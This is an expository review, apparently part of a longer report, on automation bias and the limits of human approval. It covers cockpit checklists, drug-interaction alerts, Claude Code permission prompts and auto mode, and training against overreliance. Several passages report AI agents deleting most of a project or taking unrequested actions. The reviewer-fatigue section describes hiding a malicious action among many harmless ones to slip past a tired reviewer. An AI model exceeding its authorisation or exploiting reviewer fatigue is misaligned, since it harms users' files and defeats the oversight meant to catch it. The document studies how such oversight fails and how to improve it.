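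In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) examined how checklists and monitoring fail on ordinary flights. They observed 60 flights by three airlines from two countries, recording deviations in aircraft control, navigation, communication and planning, and whether the crew noticed and corrected each one. They found both defences less effective than people generally assume, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Designing a better error trap* (2010). This evidence comes from real work, although the crews may well have been more careful than usual with an observer in the cockpit.

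Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error was the main cause. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the mistake with the checklist. The count excludes flights on which the checklist worked. In some accidents, the failure of an automatic warning also played a part. In August 2008, an MD-82 tried to take off from Madrid with its flaps in the wrong position, and the warning did not sound. This resembles an omission error, but the warning's failure alone doesn't prove that the pilots were relying on it.

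Drivers seem to adapt more deliberately. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research organisation, 14 people drove a Tesla with partial automation for a month. As they learned how its attention reminders worked and what response the car would accept, they more often looked away from the road, did something else or took both hands off the wheel during and just after a reminder. The study measured attention, so we can't tell from it how many hazards they missed.

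### What approval and override rates measure

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure measures overreliance, because most commands are harmless. If 99% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The experiment is much more informative because everyone in it saw a command they should have rejected.

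Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a simple request such as listing the files in a folder.

Override rates for drug alerts are similarly hard to interpret. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. But for most of these overrides, the doctors said they would follow the alert's advice. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and for another 27.1% they said they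 would adjust the dose as recommended.

Severe alerts do little better. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those. A single combination of two types of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts. Another study, *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. That is close to the 11% of warnings that were right in the earlier example of a flag on advice with a 2% error rate.

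An alert system can have a very high override rate and still do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing with alerts. The danger is that an occasional important alert looks just like the others.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Cognitive overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work, while desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Lighter workloads should help with overload, and removing repeated alerts should help with desensitisation. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two causes, because testers who had seen more prompts had also done more work.

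Timing also matters, because a correct and important alert can appear when nobody is ready to act on it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment.

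### Ways round the check

People who tire of a prompt often find a way to stop it appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Narrow rules can be sensible, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

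One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something", which would amount to 360 approvals in an hour.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of AI agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People are more likely to report problems than uneventful use, so these reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

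In 31 reports, the prompt gave people too little information to decide well. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. An ordinary command to build a project can start a malicious component that copies the user's login keys. A careful person could read every word of either prompt and miss the danger. In such cases *d*, the chance in the checking rule that a check reveals the error, is close to zero, so more diligence would mostly waste time.

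### When the stop is harder to dismiss

If people click through a prompt too easily, an obvious response is to make it harder to dismiss. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial between August 2006 and February 2007, using orders that would give a patient both warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination greatly increases the risk of bleeding, and Strom described it as one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

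The team assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was to avoid reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the new stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it.

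The trial nevertheless ended early, after four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed: two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the patients came to harm. About one treatment was delayed for every 28 orders that clinicians dropped after a hard stop. The trial does not show how many bleeds the stop prevented, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit justified the delays.

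The delays were the kind of harm that overreliance on an alert causes, since a generally sound rule blocked the right treatment for particular patients. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment made a similar mistake when they left out safe medicines after false alarms. A hard stop makes it harder to overrule the machine, so it suits cases where the machine is nearly always right and a delay does little damage. Even this interaction, which the researchers chose for its importance, did not fully meet that standard, because some patients, such as some with HIV, need both drugs.

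The trial's history is also a reason to be cautious about confident predictions. The ethics board first rejected the trial because it considered the hard stop so obviously effective that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. The same board later stopped the trial because of the delays.

### Replacing the person's approval

Anthropic responded to its own results by removing most of the approval prompts. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action that might do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%.

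| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals for each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Human approval as these testers practised it would have added almost nothing to the classifier, and it would have interrupted the work dozens of times in a long session.

The company published these results to defend a product change. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and in the same announcement it promoted longer autonomous runs and greater code output. The comparison deserves close scrutiny because the company has an interest in the result, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

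The experiment reports results only for dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

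Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm was defined as anything at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample of all sessions.

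The evidence therefore favours auto mode over the typical user who clicks through prompts, but it is much less informative about how auto mode compares with a careful reviewer. The earlier post concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

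### Fewer interruptions about bigger decisions

A less drastic option is to keep the checks but limit them to what matters most. In one version, which hospitals call tiering, severe alerts interrupt the prescriber and milder ones appear less intrusively. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same interaction checker. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

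The 100% acceptance rate may reflect the tiered site's use of hard stops for those alerts, rather than clinicians finding them more convincing. Acceptance of moderately severe alerts is a better indicator of attention, and it was also higher at the tiered site, at 29% against 10%. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to the hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

On 22 January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. When an interaction alert appeared on its own, prescribers accepted it 2.1% of the time before the change and 3.9% of the time after it.

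This small rise may not mean that anyone paid more attention. Prescribers accepted 398 of 19,217 such alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of the removed ones, the average would have risen by the same amount without any change in behaviour. The researchers could not tell the two severities apart in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts alone might not have improved.

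Reducing the number of alerts also did not improve responses to other alerts. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Years of frequent alerts had presumably reduced the attention people paid to them, and the reduction did not restore it. Removing about 14,800 interruptions in five months was still worthwhile if they had been useless.

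With AI agents, designers can also change how much work each check covers. A person can approve a plan at the start or review the finished work at the end, with few interruptions in between. Plans are easier to judge than raw commands because they describe a purpose, but an agent may depart from an approved plan. A final review shows what the agent did, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

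Zhong and colleagues built a file system to avoid this problem. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking and its mistakes remain reversible. The system still asks at once about access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the separate area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%.

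Users might not reject those last three changes. Somebody who has waited an hour for the work to finish wants to accept it, and could easily approve a list of several hundred changed files as automatically as they would a command prompt.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Even a well-designed request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the software that decides which actions to escalate also tires out the person it escalates them to. The model is a simulation with no human participants. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, *ℓ*, exceeds a capacity, *C*, and then becomes less reliable:

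chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, but is catching 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, mostly hard or ambiguous ones, that an AI model and some fixed rules had scored for risk. Sending a larger share of actions to the reviewer means fewer dangerous ones run automatically, but the reviewer becomes worse at catching the dangerous ones they see.

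| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything was worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a cautious system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped every attack after 50 harmless actions and began to fail only after about 100.

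Turan states that this pattern follows from the model's assumptions. If reviewers get worse with every request beyond some limit, extra requests must eventually do harm, unless they catch enough danger to make up for it. The model can't be used to determine where that point lies for real people. It also assumes that reviewers catch every dangerous command early in a session, which looks far too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at that stage. With a reviewer like that, even the best escalation rate would let through at least 83% of the dangerous actions, because limiting requests can only keep checking from getting worse.

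### Letting people write the rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Its task required 11 of them, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

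One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. Before the day began, people in the third group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The times in the table include writing the rules.

| How permissions worked | People | Prompts per person | Seconds spent on permissions | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved |
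|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 120 | 54% | 46% |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 129 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until later, and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without further effort.

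The group that wrote rules differed statistically reliably from the group that decided every action, but not from the AI-assisted group once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some extra people for the rules group alone, so the assignment was not fully random. The approval rates in the last column need particular care because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so those who answered may have been more permissive. A prompt that someone has asked for may also feel like the system working properly, and so look safer than it is.

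Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because an action outside the original request isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, everyone in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and a traveller might well want that call. These figures therefore overstate overreliance. They also aren't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, which is much closer to ordinary work.

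The AI-assisted group is the most relevant to selective escalation. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so it made none of the mistakes that the classifier in auto mode can make. It also cut the prompts from 18 to 10. Yet people approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that had to decide on all 18 actions. A day of 18 actions is probably too short to cause fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts might appear only over weeks. But the result shows that an agent's software can send every unrequested action to a person and still lose much of the protection because the person approves many of them.

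Part of the reason may be that the prompts described each action in plain language but did not point out that it went beyond the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended. A prompt could, for example, state that the user had asked for a ride to the airport but not for the lounge pass. Yan's simulation would be an easy place to test that wording before trying it with users' real bank accounts.

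## Training and practice with failures

Training tries to change the person who uses the software, whereas confidence displays, first answers and approval prompts change the software itself or the order of the work. An employer can tell staff about automation bias, expose them to the system's failures during practice, or have them regularly work without the system so that they keep the skill to judge it.

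These three methods should change different parts of the checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Telling people that the system makes mistakes should raise *p*, the error rate they expect. Experiencing a failure should raise *p* more convincingly, and may also raise *d*, the chance that a check finds the error, because people learn what a failure looks like. Practice without the system should keep *d* high and *c* low, because people who are out of practice find fewer errors and take longer to check.

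### Explaining the bias

In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students one of three sets of instructions before they flew four simulated flights. As in the first experiment, all the students knew that the automated aid could be wrong. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they had to. The third group also had to check, and the experimenters explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid both. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

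| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who were told about automation bias made reliably fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Telling students to check made no reliable difference by itself. None of the instructions had a detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

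Later summaries disagree about this result, and at least one credits the training with reducing omission errors. The original data show that it reduced commission errors, and *Automation bias and errors*, the version that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, agrees. It makes sense that the training would help more with commission errors, because a wrong instruction on the screen gives people something to check, whereas nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid misses. The result also partly reconciles the reviews that disagree about training, because the explanation reduced the bias without eliminating it. It cut commission errors by about a third, but students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. There is no figure for how often the trained students rejected correct instructions, so any harm from their extra caution is unknown.

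The same experiment tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students flew alone and the other 96 flew in crews of two. The pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and did multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Crews made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not help either.

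That is a poor result for adding a second observer. Students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their sums, or each person may have relied on the other to watch. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in crews of pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. An organisation that adds a second reviewer therefore can't assume that the two reviewers will catch errors independently.

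### More checking without better choices

A more recent experiment shows why it is risky to judge training by how much people check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them students, acted as human resources staff. In each of two tasks, a dashboard rated ten job applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. The dashboard was wrong about three of the ten. It overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

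Some participants received only basic instructions. Others also read that similar systems had made errors, and were told to check all the relevant information. A third group read the basic instructions and a statement that data protection law made them responsible for the decision. Participants saw either a single matching score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

People who read the error warning checked more on some measures. In the first task, they opened an average of 15.2 pages about applicants' qualifications and personality, compared with 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They made 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the comparison group made 4.10 in the first and 4.46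 in the second. Neither the reminder of responsibility nor the type of display significantly affected the choices.

The task left little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices. The warned group also spent extra time on chatbot conversations in the second task, but this could not have revealed the dashboard's errors, which were visible only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds.

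The warned group also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale against 3.72 for the comparison group. Checking may make people more confident even when they find nothing. An employer who evaluated this training with a questionnaire or by counting clicks would have concluded that it worked.

### Meeting failures in practice

Experiencing an actual failure might persuade people more than an abstract warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied training that exposed people to rare failures of an aid in a simulated control room task. In their first experiment of this kind, the failures were wrong diagnoses. People who had seen some in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur. However, in a companion study, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of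 Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), they did not check more when the aid was silent.

The companion study tested the opposite case, in which the aid failed to raise an alarm. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. In a four-hour first session, they learned to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session on another day, they practised with an aid that announced each fault, diagnosed it and proposed a repair.

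All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

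| Failure of the aid | Students making the error: only warned | Students making the error: practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who practiced with missed alarms made far fewer omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault than students who had only received a warning. They also looked at the system's readings more often when no alarm was showing, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. By the second missed alarm, the two groups were almost equal, because most of the students who had only been warned had by then experienced a real failure. Training therefore let students learn beforehand what they would otherwise have learned from the first failure. This could be valuable in a control room or a hospital, where the first failure may hurt somebody.

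But the students did not apply the lesson to other kinds of failure. Three-quarters of them followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had just missed two faults in front of them. The study had only 23 students and one wrong diagnosis, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit. Still, the result matches the earlier experiment, in which practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people watch more closely for missed alarms. Training would have to include every important kind of failure, but designers can only include the kinds they know about.

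Checking the diagnosis did help. Students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Yet a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Lyell's medical students showed the same "looking but not seeing" with the drug reference. Training that only makes people open the right pages would not help students like these.

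### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The most prominent recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved doctors with much longer training. Qazi's group recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

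Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received the errors also gave the correct leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

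Both groups in the trial had taken the course, so the comparison shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable to wrong advice, but not whether training made them less vulnerable. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give wrong advice to people with and without it. The same researchers' later trial of confidence cues also required every participant to have had training, so it can't show the effect of training either.

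Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a different objection in a reply to the trial, which is that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may have arisen because good advice helped the other physicians.

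If doctors defer to any confident source, including a textbook, teaching them about the particular weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem. Practice in checking a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms might do more.

### How long a lesson lasts

Skitka's students flew right after their instructions, Kupfer's participants read theirs just before they began, and the engineering students encountered the practice failures and the real ones in the same session. None of these experiments brought people back weeks later. Qazi's physicians had finished their course before they were tested, but there was no untrained group to compare them with, so their scores don't show how much of the training had lasted.

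There is a good reason to expect such lessons to fade. Suppose a reviewer meets two failures in ten practice cases and then estimates the system's error rate simply by counting. After *n* correct recommendations in a row, the estimate is

expected error rate = 2 / (10 + *n*)

In the earlier illustration, a check was worth making only when the expected error rate was about 5% or more. This reviewer's expected error rate would fall to that level after 32 correct recommendations. If the system's true error rate is 2%, there is about an even chance that the first 32 recommendations will all be correct. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day could therefore lose the effect of the training in one morning. People may remember a dramatic failure for much longer than this simple count implies, even though they would keep seeing evidence in their daily work that errors are rare.

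Kupfer and colleagues recommend regularly reminding staff of possible errors. They also suggest building deliberate errors into the system and pointing out the ones that staff overlook. This would keep staff expecting errors and give them feedback on their real performance. But the planted errors should include problems that the system fails to flag, since practice with wrong recommendations does not seem to prepare people for missing ones. The organisation would also need a reliable way to remove each planted error before it affected a patient or an applicant.

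No workplace trial appears to have given such training to some staff and not to others, then compared how many of the system's errors each group caught. Kupfer and colleagues call for tests in real work settings, where staff have more applicants to assess and more competing demands. The case for training at work therefore rests on short experiments, nearly all with students.

### Keeping the skill to work alone

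A reviewer who stays suspicious of the system still needs the skill to find its mistakes. As the formula for disagreements showed, a reviewer's disagreement with the machine is much weaker evidence that the machine is wrong if the reviewer's own accuracy drops.

Pilots have worried about losing skills to automation for longer than doctors have. A study by Casner's team, described by the news service Inside Science, found some erosion of pilots' cognitive skills, such as reasoning and troubleshooting. The team recommended more practice in flight or on simulators, and some airlines had begun to encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. In a US survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

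There is much more concern about clinical deskilling than direct evidence of it. Sánchez found only one study, on colonoscopy, that showed it directly. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

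Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance.

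A change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of skill, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. But the difference could also come from the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had been referred.

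The result is harder to interpret because the examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may overstate AI's benefit because exposure to AI makes doctors in the comparison group worse. Data from a nearby centre that never introduced AI could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study had none.

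Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument. Doctors search most carefully during withdrawal, and its length could strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

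A longer Japanese study, however, found that detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, during which half of its examination rooms had AI. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it, matching the patients on their characteristics. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant change. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, nearly three times as many as in the Polish study.

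This is reassuring about adenomas in general, but a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Since the study did not assign patients at random, those with more serious disease may also have ended up more often in the rooms without AI.

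Both studies mainly concern doctors who already knew how to work alone. Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never develop that skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied this possibility in a prospective trial in Norway that included doctors with different levels of experience.

The usual proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling this practice in routine work or simulation, and measuring performance with and without AI separately. They distinguish automation bias from a gradual shift of effort towards other parts of the job, a shift that is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI fails.

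In the months after AI was introduced, however, the Polish doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, and adenoma detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, working without AI about half the time did not prevent it. Deliberate practice might work better if it included feedback on what the doctor had missed, for example by replaying recorded examinations in which the adenomas are already known. Doctors could do this in quiet hours, without withholding a useful system from patients.

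## Incentives, accountability and workload rules

A hospital has quiet hours for practice only if its managers allow time for them. Managers also decide how many cases a reviewer must finish in a day, who takes the blame for a mistake, and whether disagreeing with the software is more work than agreeing. In the checking rule, these decisions mainly affect *L*, the reviewer's own loss from a missed error, and *c*, the time and effort a check takes. Changing either could make reviewers check more, even if the software and their knowledge of it stay the same.

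### Having to answer for the result

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation errors, using the same flight simulation as Skitka's NASA experiments. They made some students accountable, meaning that the students expected to justify their performance to somebody else. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than students who were not. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. People seem to take more care over whatever they expect to have to explain, so asking reviewers only about their speed is unlikely to make them check more carefully.

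In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 experiment, imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots, and those who felt accountable also checked more.

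Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's request may add little accountability. The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors is also weak evidence that accountability prevents errors, because careful people may both feel more responsible and check more. In Kupfer's study, participants choosing between job applicants did no better after reading that they were legally responsible for the decision. A sentence in a policy document probably won't change how responsible people feel.

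*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. The aid identified targets correctly either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those who were accountable. With 40% of the advice wrong, extra checking would often have caught an error, which it seldom does at work.

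Lerner (2003) reviews the wider research on accountability and treats it as an open question when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. A reviewer whose manager obviously wants approvals meets at most the first of these conditions.

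### Better advice and less effort

Even a reviewer who feels accountable may decide that a very accurate system isn't worth checking. Dell'Acqua models this choice formally in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). A worker can either make an effort to find the right answer for certain or follow the machine without effort, and makes the effort only if the machine's chance of being wrong outweighs it.

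Suppose checking a case takes enough effort that a worker does it only when the system has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the system is 85% likely to be right, the worker checks the case and always gets it right. If the system is 95% likely to be right, the worker accepts its answer and is wrong 5% of the time. The more accurate system therefore leads to more mistakes. This assumes that a check always finds the right answer, which few real checks do.

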